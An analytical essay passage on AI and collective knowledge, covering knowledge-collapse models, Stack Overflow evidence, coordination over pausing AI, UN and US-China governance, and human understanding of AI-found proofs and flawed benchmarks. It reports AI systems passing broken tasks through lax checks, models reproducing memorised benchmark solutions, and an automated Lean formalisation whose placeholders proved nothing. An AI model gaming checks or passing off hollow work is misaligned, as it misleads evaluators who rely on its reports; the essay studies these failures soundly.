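Kallel and El Louadi think the main model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI contributes no general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. They add that AI can help people share what they learn, for instance by turning an engineer's one-off fix into documentation. If these effects were large enough, better AI would increase the stock of shared knowledge. The main model may still describe AI safety assessment fairly well for now, because no computer can automatically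 check whether a new system will behave well after its release, and AI has so far been poor at designing evaluations.

Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare in the model. The same effort adds more to the shared stock of knowledge, and a larger stock gives people more reason to learn. But in very large communities, the level of AI accuracy at which general knowledge collapses completely grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge, so doubling that level requires roughly squaring the number of people. When Acemoglu and colleagues also let more accurate AI improve the pooling, general knowledge still dwindles in the long run unless the pooling improves exponentially and at a high enough rate.

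Pooling may not always help. Nobody in this model studies to gain general knowledge, so a plentiful free supply of it can't make anyone study less. In Rogers' model it can, because people who can copy stop investigating. Fetzer's *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* raises a similar concern that people have less incentive to retrace how knowledge came about when AI shares it without friction. It also matters who does the pooling. Using a separate model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing several specialised AI aggregators with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

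The most controversial remedy is for a regulator to add random noise to AI recommendations so that people still have a reason to learn. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, describes a policy in two phases. A temporary moratorium on the AI's advice lets general knowledge recover, and a permanent cap then holds the AI's accuracy at the best long-run level. In the model, the moratorium works only if enough knowledge remains for people to rebuild it without AI.

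Kallel and El Louadi object that no developer wants to degrade its own product, and that countries ahead in AI have little interest in a cap. They think rules for single professions are more realistic, and they prefer better pooling to either. Blurring also carries an immediate risk, since a safety panel given a deliberately worse report might approve a dangerous system. Nobody knows the best level of accuracy because nobody has measured the quantities that determine it.

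### People who teach anyway

Everyone in the model is alike, lives for one period and learns only for private reward. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, replies that real communities also contain older specialists who devote themselves to passing on what they know. She draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues into why human lives are so long. In every population they studied, about a third of adult women were past childbearing age and still productive, and their work helped children to survive and learn. Robbins thinks senior professionals play a similar role. They teach for the sake of apprentices and their own reputations, so AI doesn't remove their reason for doing it. (She would also have them audit AI output.)

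In the equation, these specialists add a constant inflow that doesn't depend on anyone else's effort. If everyone else stops learning and the specialists supply an inflow of 0.05, a tenth of the original amount, X settles near 0.68, about a third of its original level. The chance of a good general judgment is then about 0.59. Robbins notes that this constant inflow is mathematically much the same as the inflow from synthetic data.

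Her specialists prevent a complete collapse, and with them an extremely accurate AI need not leave people worse off. Suppose a decision succeeds only if both the general and the specific judgment are right. Before AI, with X at 2, people who got the specific part right 60% of the time would succeed about half the time. With perfect specific advice from AI and X at 0.68, they succeed 59% of the time and save themselves the effort of learning. But if they had been getting the specific part right 80% of the time before AI, their success rate would fall from 67% to 59%.

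The specialists don't restore what the community has lost. X is still only a third of its former level, and AI still discourages everyone else. Specialists also retire, and their replacements must come from today's beginners. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level work interrupts the passing of tacit knowledge from experts to novices. If that happens widely, Robbins's constant inflow may last only one generation.

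A government or foundation can, however, pay specialists in AI assessment to investigate failures and publish what they find. Such funding is the usual remedy for an undersupplied public good. The supply of new shared knowledge then depends on a budget, and much less on whether anyone has a private reason to learn.

### What happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence so far comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared it with four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were programming sites, one Russian and one Chinese, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were for university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time.

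In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to these comparison sites, and the gap reached about 25% by the end of that period. Weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, but now they dropped far faster, from around 60,000 to 40,000. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably affected the comparison sites a little too.

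Votes per post hardly changed, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have displaced only bad posts. Experts cut back about as much as novices. This is a problem for Robbins's argument, which requires experienced people to keep contributing when others stop. The experts may have had fewer questions to answer, but the public still got less from them.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed the site until November 2025. By then, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below what the earlier trend would have predicted. The estimate doesn't use comparison sites, so it includes the effect of anything else that drove people away over those three years.

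Han and colleagues also used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python, the most common language on the site. They checked the model against 124 questions on which four human raters had agreed. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%. But the total was much smaller. If Python questions also fell by 80%, only 20 remain of every 100 that the old trend would have produced. About 11 of those 20 would be advanced, compared with 15 of the original 100, so the number of advanced questions probably fell too, by perhaps a quarter.

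The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) took 2,206 popular articles created since 2020 and used GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, to write an article under each title. They compared the articles that resembled GPT-3.5's version with those that didn't, over the 12 months before and after ChatGPT's release.

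Among articles up to six months old, those that resembled GPT-3.5's version lost about 29,000 monthly views each relative to the others. They also lost about seven monthly edits, a result that Lyu and colleagues call suggestive and that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Acemoglu and colleagues (two of whom also worked on the Wikipedia study) describe the pattern more confidently, as a decline in both reading and writing articles.

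Even the drop in views is only relative, because activity on the similar articles changed little while activity on the dissimilar ones rose. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so many of the dissimilar articles may have been about later events, which could attract readers and editors for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

### Whether fewer posts mean less knowledge

A question that hundreds of people have already asked adds almost nothing to what programmers collectively know, so little is lost if ChatGPT now answers it instead of the site. Repeat questions like this could account for much of the fall in basic questions, although Han and colleagues point out that beginners get started on easy problems. This explanation is less convincing for advanced questions, which are more likely to produce an answer that nobody has written down before.

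Kallel and El Louadi also suggest that the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, and that people may use the time they save to solve harder problems and publish the results. Counting posts on one site can't distinguish these possibilities from a real loss. Kallel and El Louadi propose studying firms or teams that adopt AI at different times, and tracking both how much each contributor shares publicly and how many stop sharing.

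Public sharing also seems to have weakened on GitHub, where programmers store code and review each other's work. *Coding Alone?* found that as people adopted AI tools, their output became less closely tied to how much they took part in public exchanges. The study does not establish whether they now share what they know through other channels.

The model also implies that AI should eventually give worse advice if the shared knowledge it draws on is running down, which can be tested without counting posts. This has not happened in programming. After three years of falling activity on Stack Overflow, AI systems beat the expert's solution on most of the scientific programs mentioned earlier. This counts against a rapid collapse, but programming is an easy case for AI because a computer can test whether code works and the old posts are still there to learn from. In fields without automatic checks,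 worse advice might take longer to appear and be harder to notice.

If the knowledge has moved into private chats, it still exists but is largely no longer a public good. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the companies running the models own the data from these conversations and can learn from it, while competitors and the public cannot. Someone who finds a strange failure in an AI system and discusses it only with that system may have informed only its developer. An independent evaluator might then have to rediscover the failure or request the information from the company whose system they are evaluating.

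## Why a correct answer may not be enough: coordination and self-government

The arguments from cultural learning and shared knowledge weaken as AI gets better at finding things out. If AI systems could reliably investigate new failures and publish everything they learned, nobody would need human evaluators to keep producing knowledge. Two other arguments for human institutions would remain. People who have to act together may need more than a correct report for each person, and a society that follows advice it doesn't understand may have stopped governing itself. Both arguments are easiest to examine by imagining an AI that never makes a mistake.

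### Knowing what the other side knows

Two companies are each about to train a more powerful system. The AI correctly tells each of them in private that both would do better to pause until safety methods improve. The table shows what a company gains from each choice, in arbitrary units.

| | The other company pauses | The other company carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Carry on | 3 | 3 |

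If a company thinks the other will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average, while carrying on is worth 3 whatever the other does. Pausing therefore makes sense only if p is at least 0.75. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, although any of them could catch a hare alone.

Suppose company A believes the AI's report but thinks there is only a 70% chance that company B believes it. Even if B would certainly pause if it believed the report, A can expect only 2.8 from pausing, so it carries on. B reasons the same way and carries on too. Each gets 3 instead of 4, although both received correct advice and believed it.

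Raising A's confidence that B believes the report from 70% to 90% may not be enough, because B will pause only if it is also confident enough that A will pause too. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B has this confidence, A puts the chance that B pauses at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is just too low for A to pause. So A carries on even though it believes the report and is fairly sure that B does too.

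Common knowledge removes these doubts. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Announcing a fact in front of everybody is the simplest way to make it common knowledge. If the AI presents its report with both companies in the room, and each sees the other accept it, neither has to guess. Real groups only approximate common knowledge, but that is enough here as long as each company's overall confidence reaches 75%.

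Coordinating a pause gets harder with more companies. If a pause helps only when all five companies join, each depends on the other four. If each of those four is 90% likely to pause, independently of the rest, the chance that all four do is about 66%. The fifth should join only if each of the others is at least 93% likely to pause.

Common knowledge of the danger doesn't guarantee restraint either. A company that expects its rival to carry on still does best by carrying on too, so each also needs a reason to expect the other to pause, such as a public promise. The table also assumes that a company gains nothing extra by carrying on while its rival pauses. If carrying on in that case were worth 3.5, a company would need to be about 86% confident that its rival would pause, rather than 75%, before pausing itself. If it were worth more than 4, carrying on would always be the better choice,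 however much the companies knew about each other, and only some form of enforcement would help. The argument from coordination therefore applies to parties that would prefer to hold back if they could count on the others to do the same.

### What panels and dialogues add

Several international projects try to give governments the same facts about AI. One of the first was the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it, so an official who reads it knows that officials elsewhere have the same text.

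The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It has 40 members from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). They serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and sent it to all 193 member states, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A fuller report is due in 2027. The panel assesses evidence and has no power to regulate.

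Ressa said the panel included only findings backed by broad scientific consensus. This makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it also takes time, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's own warning that evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act. An AI that was always right would be much faster, but it would not automatically have the effect that Ressa claimed for the report, which she called the moment when the world "stops being able to say it didn't know". A government that receives the same document as 192 others can still disbelieve it, but it can't claim ignorance or assume that the others are ignorant.

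Without such a panel, many governments would have to rely on someone else's assessment of AI. The preliminary report found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. It also found that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover 90% of that computing power.

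On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China about the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to "AI". The difference does no harm, because each side knows what the other means.

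The channel is the part most relevant to common knowledge. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. He added that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country.

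An agreed threshold would also make silence informative, since without one it could mean almost anything. If both governments know which incidents call for an alert, silence means that the other side either knows of no such incident or is hiding one. By mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

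Before the next summit, in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

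So far, the main result is an agreement to keep talking, and it is hard to point to any decision that these bodies have changed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought after the September summit that this might be close to the most the relationship could support. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If he values that lead highly enough, this is the case in which carrying on alone has a payoff above 4, and even sharing every relevant fact would not produce restraint.

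### A machine that both sides trust

The shared facts in this game don't have to come from people. If both companies trusted the same AI, and each knew that the other did, a public announcement from the AI would work at least as well as one from a panel.

Suppose the danger is real. An AI would detect it 99% of the time, but each company thinks the other is only 70% likely to believe the AI, so neither pauses and each gets 3. A human panel would detect the danger only 90% of the time, but both companies accept its verdicts and know that the other does. They pause whenever it warns them and get 3.9 on average, a gain of 0.9. If they came to trust the AI in the same way, they would get 3.99, a further gain of 0.09. This example leaves out false alarms, but it shows why a more accurate assessor may add little until the parties trust it and know that the others do too.

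To trust the AI jointly, both sides would need evidence that it was accurate on this kind of question and assurance that it wasn't secretly favouring the other side. Favouritism is a serious concern because American and Chinese companies develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models. Both sides would also have to confirm that they were consulting the same unaltered system and that nobody had tampered with the question or the answer. Each side would then have to know that the other was satisfied on all these points.

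Each side could instead consult its own AI and compare the answers. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) discusses scientific publishing by AI agents. He warns that agents that look independent may share underlying models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence. He recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgment before it sees the others'. He also wants an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for each agent, because an agent that its operator can copy or replace has little reputation to lose. This advice applies equally well to rival governments.

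An AI that never makes a mistake has no errors to share, but the two sides don't know it is infallible. They have to learn this from evidence that both can examine, and at first they would probably rely on inspectors who understand the AI well enough to vouch for it to their own governments. These inspectors would check the AI instead of the danger itself. Only a few might be needed, and after decades of good experience there might be no need for any. Coordination requires shared trust, and it requires people only as long as that trust depends on them.

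### Heidari and Mohseni's test for delegation

Heidari and Mohseni make a case for human understanding that doesn't depend on rivalry. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly without revealing why its answers are correct. They think people should use it, but someone would still have to choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. If the oracle became unavailable, nobody could continue its work.

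Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding, pursued in service of human ends and values. It is collective in that people grasp the whole between them, though no one person has to grasp all of it. It is durable only if each generation of researchers learns to understand the results again, so archiving them isn't enough.

They divide understanding into three abilities: explaining a claim along with its assumptions and limits, challenging it and, if necessary, rejecting it, and continuing the work without depending on a particular AI system. They expect heavy reliance on AI to erode the last two most easily. For instance, a student can often follow an AI's explanation of a proof without being able to find a flaw in it or produce a similar proof.

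Their test for delegating a task to AI, mentioned earlier, has two parts, understanding and direction. Understanding matters in itself and because people need it to correct failures. This part also requires people to keep the skills they would need to examine the AI's results without its help. Direction matters because a society needs to decide together what to pursue. This part covers both which questions matter and what findings mean for people.

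Heidari and Mohseni argue that public institutions and the communities that research affects should decide its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers should decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. They admit that the boundary between these decisions is blurred. For example, how much evidence is enough is partly a question of values when a mistake would have serious consequences.

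How much researchers can delegate to AI under this test depends on the task. In a systematic review, AI can find and screen the studies, because most of the understanding comes from putting them together. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the participants is the method, so using AI would change what the research is. Most delegation is acceptable when researchers check whether their own results reproduce. In peer review, a named human must remain responsible.

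Nobody can observe whether a researcher formed a view before asking an AI. Heidari and Mohseni therefore prefer to test whether people can defend their work without AI, in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. By this standard, members of the safety panel in the opening example could use the older system as much as they liked, provided they could defend their verdict to a sceptical minister without it.

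### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni call a finding "verified" if someone has checked that it is correct by methods the community accepts, such as independent replication or a formal proof check. They call it "understood" if people can also explain, defend and contest it. The difference is clearest in mathematics, where a computer can sometimes confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it.

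An early case was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken showed that any smallest map needing a fifth colour would contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map, so no map needs a fifth colour.

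To prove the four-color theorem, Appel and Haken had a computer check more cases than any person could go through, and mathematicians debated whether the two had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its overall strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

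On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

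The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Many of the manuscripts are therefore not yet even verified.

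A correct manuscript can still be unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is one person's reaction to one paper, but even a perfect proof could provoke the same reaction.

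An earlier result shows that people can sometimes close the gap quickly. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a companion paper, published the same day, in which nine mathematicians verified the argument and translated it into terms others could use. Experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before the field could absorb it.

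If each of the 372 families needed a team of nine, the teams would have 3,348 places to fill. Many of the results are surely easier than that one, and a mathematician can join more than one team. But findings that nobody understands could pile up even if every manuscript were correct.

People also have to check what a formal proof has established. Park describes two attempts to formalise the disproof in Lean. In the first, an automated system filled gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. In the second, a team completed the formalisation only by assuming the two deepest results the argument relies on. Someone had to read the formal versions closely to discover this. An AI that never erred would not have used empty placeholders, but people would still need to know which assumptions its proof contained.

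Heidari and Mohseni suggest four rules for managing the gap. Papers should state whether any human can explain why an AI-found result holds. Anyone whose argument relies on a finding nobody understands should disclose this. Funders and institutions should pay for and credit the work of turning verified findings into understood ones. OpenAI says it will support this work by funding workshops and conferences. The work should begin with findings whose failure would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, that many other findings depend on, or that affect what a society decides to pursue. An AI's report that a powerful new system is safe would rank near the top on all three criteria.

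### Five objections and how well the answers hold

The most pressing objection is that understanding takes time. If AI could cure a disease years sooner, more people would die if we insisted on human-led research. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test applies to what enters the scientific record as understood, and that people could still use a treatment before anyone can explain it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works.

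In extreme emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers skip the work of understanding during the research itself. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to agree through a democratic process. Researchers would have to disclose that they had skipped this work and give the results priority for later study. Humans would still decide which questions mattered. Heidari and Mohseni concede that a drawback remains, because people who are explaining a result that already works aren't looking for new ones.

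This is a good answer for medicine, because a clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why. It is weaker for AI safety, because no trial can safely replace understanding when the feared failure is rare or catastrophic. A company racing its competitors can also describe almost any release as urgent. Requiring a democratic decision would prevent the company from judging the urgency itself, but there is currently no democratic process for deciding on AI releases.

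Another of their replies is that humanity must be able to rebuild or replace the systems it depends on. This applies even to an AI that is right about everything, because it can still become unavailable if there is a war, a technical failure or a price increase by its owner.

The next objection is that scientists depend on other people's expertise all the time. One reply, discussed earlier, is that people can question a human expert and hold them to account. But people can question an AI too. If an AI explains a result well enough for some human specialists to explain and criticise it without help, the community understands the result and the test is satisfied. The reply therefore matters only for results that no human can follow even with an excellent teacher. For those, Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, and insist only that people want more from science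 than knowledge.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that the community has to be human, even if AI systems explain and criticise scientific claims. In their view, an AI system's understanding would still not be human understanding, and understanding serves human ends only when humans have it. They add that AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and that nobody can sanction them as members, although their developers can be held to account. OpenAI, for example, takes responsibility for the correctness of an earlier set of proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, while crediting its AI with the arguments.

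The first half of the answer is almost true by definition, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that science has to aim at human understanding. The second half may stop being true. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) gives a simpler argument that avoids both problems. Understanding belongs to whoever has it, so an AI's discovery doesn't by itself give any person a better grasp of the world. Helping people gain that grasp is a separate task, whatever status the AI has.

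The fourth objection is that an AI that understood human values perfectly could choose research questions better than today's funders, who usually consult few of the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni answer that people partly form their values by deliberating, so a correct prediction of what they would choose can't replace the choosing. Their comparison with an election makes the same point. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI proposals if people set the standards for judging them, can explain why they accept them, have real authority to reject them and are open about any rejections.

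This is the strongest of the five answers because making the AI more accurate does not weaken it. But its scope is limited, since Heidari and Mohseni would reserve full deliberation for major decisions and delegate many routine ones. A body that approved every proposal it received might also formally meet their conditions without deciding anything, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from honest agreement with very good proposals.

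The last objection is that scientists have always lost understanding of parts of their work. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers calculate by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when one group gave up a task in the past, its understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers or specialists. AI can take over a task without anyone keeping that understanding. It can also take over the checking and criticism through which people would otherwise notice mistakes.

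That difference is real, but it shows only that the loss could happen. The Erdős result suggests that people can keep up with one important finding when experts set aside time for it, while the October release suggests that they may not keep up with hundreds at once. The answer holds best where AI produces results faster than specialists can study them, which depends on the number of specialists as well as on the AI.

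### What self-government requires people to understand

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for people to understand AI: to correct its failures, to govern themselves, and because understanding is valuable in itself. Only the first would weaken if someone verifiably solved alignment. The value of understanding in itself would still be a good reason to study AI, but hardly a reason to delay a release until a panel has met, since people can enjoy understanding a system years after others start using it. Any lasting need for institutions that assess AI therefore has to come mainly from self-government.

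Parliaments regulate banks and medicines that few of their members could explain. Secretary-General António Guterres's claim at the launch of the UN panel's report that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand" is therefore too strong if taken literally. Zhu and colleagues offer a more workable standard, in which the understanding a person needs depends on their role. A materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things about it.

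Suppose an AI correctly estimates that a new system has a 0.05% chance of causing a disaster. If people think the disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as the system's benefits are good, releasing the system is worthwhile at any risk below about 0.1%, so a 0.05% risk is acceptable. If they think it would be 10,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.01%, and the risk is too high. Two citizens could therefore accept the AI's estimate and still disagree about the release.

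If the AI's report describes the system as "safe", the AI has already chosen a figure such as 1,000 for them. To contest that choice, somebody has to know that the word "safe" depends on it, and find out what the AI counted as a disaster and whose benefits it included. They don't need to know how the AI arrived at 0.05%. This is considerably less than Heidari and Mohseni ask of scientists, but more than most people would learn from reading the verdict.

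An honest AI could list these choices for anyone who asked, and a perfect one would probably do so without being asked. Citizens would then need to understand the list and have somewhere to argue about it and change the outcome. A scientific panel could help them understand it, but a legislature or a citizens' assembly would usually be a more legitimate place than a group of experts to argue about the choices and change the outcome.

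## The case for human experts in the assessment of AI

Citizens can't argue about what counts as a disaster in an AI's report until somebody notices that the report depends on such a choice. Assessors make such choices at five steps. They decide what to measure, write the tests and check them for faults, judge any work that a computer can't score, interpret the results, and answer for the conclusion. The case for human experts is much stronger at some of these steps than at others.

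### Choosing what to measure

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test made entirely of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released the test in 2026. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. He selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on the site that were still open. An AI system solves a problem by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean, so a computer does all the marking. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other systems solved none.

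Most of the human judgment went into the selection. Bloom required that a solution, if a person had produced it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He calls the result "a very personal and subjective judgement" and admits that it favours his own interests. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum.

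A different selection would have given a very different impression of AI. Bloom had previously criticised people for using his website to measure AI progress, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Another team ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to an open library had by then translated into Lean, and it resolved nine. The set depended on what people had happened to translate, so it is hard to say how significant those nine results are. On Epoch's hardest set of problems with known answers, Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 88% in June. An assessor could use these figures to argue that AI has nearly mastered research mathematics or that it has hardly started.

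An AI could probably predict which open problems mathematicians would find interesting, and might do it better than Bloom. But Bloom belongs to the field whose interests his list is supposed to reflect, and his colleagues can tell him that it has too many problems about Sidon sets. In safety assessment, the choice of questions matters more and the audience is wider. METR tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research, but did not test its alignment. Somebody who heard only that the model had "passed" would not know what METR had tested.

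Experts also have to make sure a test measures what they chose to measure. AI wrote the Lean versions of 18 of the 68 conjectures, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. Lean can't do this, because it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Epoch AI says that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

### Finding the faults in a test

Experts have a poor record at spotting faulty test questions. SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix real bugs in open-source software, using hidden checks to verify each fix. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers for each problem and more than 5,000 reviews in total, and kept 500 problems as a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified.

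OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's re-examination of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole vetted set was faulty. In one problem, the hidden checks required a function with a particular name that was not in the description, so a programmer could fix the bug perfectly and still fail.

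People identified these faults, but they used o3's failures to work out where to look. AI also helped to expose a second weakness. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the test, and all three could reproduce details of problems or official solutions that they must have seen in training. OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which two groups then reviewed separately. In one group, AI agents ran the checks and inspected the code before a researcher made the final judgment, and 200 tasks were called broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and called 249 broken. The engineers formed their own view before seeing the machine's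 analysis, a sensible precaution against the problem Cheng and Houben worry about, where a group settles too early on what an AI tells it.

The two groups differed most over checks that were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. Lax checks inflate the score of the AI system being tested, so if AI auditors tend to overlook them, other AI systems will look better than they are. But we can't tell from the comparison which group was right, and the engineers may just have been stricter.

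Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score only about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Mathematicians had similar trouble with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult problems with known answers. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and when Epoch arranged second reviews of a random sample, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid but had people check them before it published new scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June Epoch corrected 135 of the original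 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% were either corrected or removed.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. Correcting them raised the models' scores but barely changed their ranking, so the faulty test had made AI look weaker than it was. If a company uses such tests to decide whether a model is dangerous, a typing mistake in the answer key could lead it to underestimate the danger.

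AI can also find mistakes in published research. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looked for objective errors in AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations. The table compares the four audits.

| Material | What pointed to possible faults | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems | Repeated failures by o3 on 138 problems | At least six engineers per problem | 82 faulty |
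| SWE-bench Pro, 731 tasks | An automated filter, which flagged 286 | Five engineers per task | 249 broken |
| | | AI agents and a researcher | 200 broken |
| FrontierMath, 350 problems | An AI-assisted review, which flagged about a third | Human reviewers | 135 corrected, 12 removed |
| Published AI papers | A GPT-5 checker, with 316 suspected mistakes reviewed | Human experts | 263 confirmed |

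It would be hard to defend auditing a test without AI after this, since AI led people to faults that several rounds of expert review had missed. But the organisations still asked people to decide, and those people rejected about one in six of the suspected mistakes in the AI papers. This shows that the flags weren't good enough to accept unread, though it doesn't yet show that a human check makes the final result more accurate.

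A less obvious problem with having experts check only what AI flags is that they can correct its false alarms but will never learn what it missed. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks in SWE-bench Pro that the filter hadn't flagged. The earlier audit likewise left out the problems that o3 solved reliably, where one would expect to find checks that pass bad work. Experts could examine a random sample of the remaining tasks, though Epoch's second reviews suggest that they would miss a good deal as well.

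### Judging work that has no answer key

Many things people want from AI have no answer key. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two attempts to have AI agents answer unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering. The researchers who had done the original work judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one attempt with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

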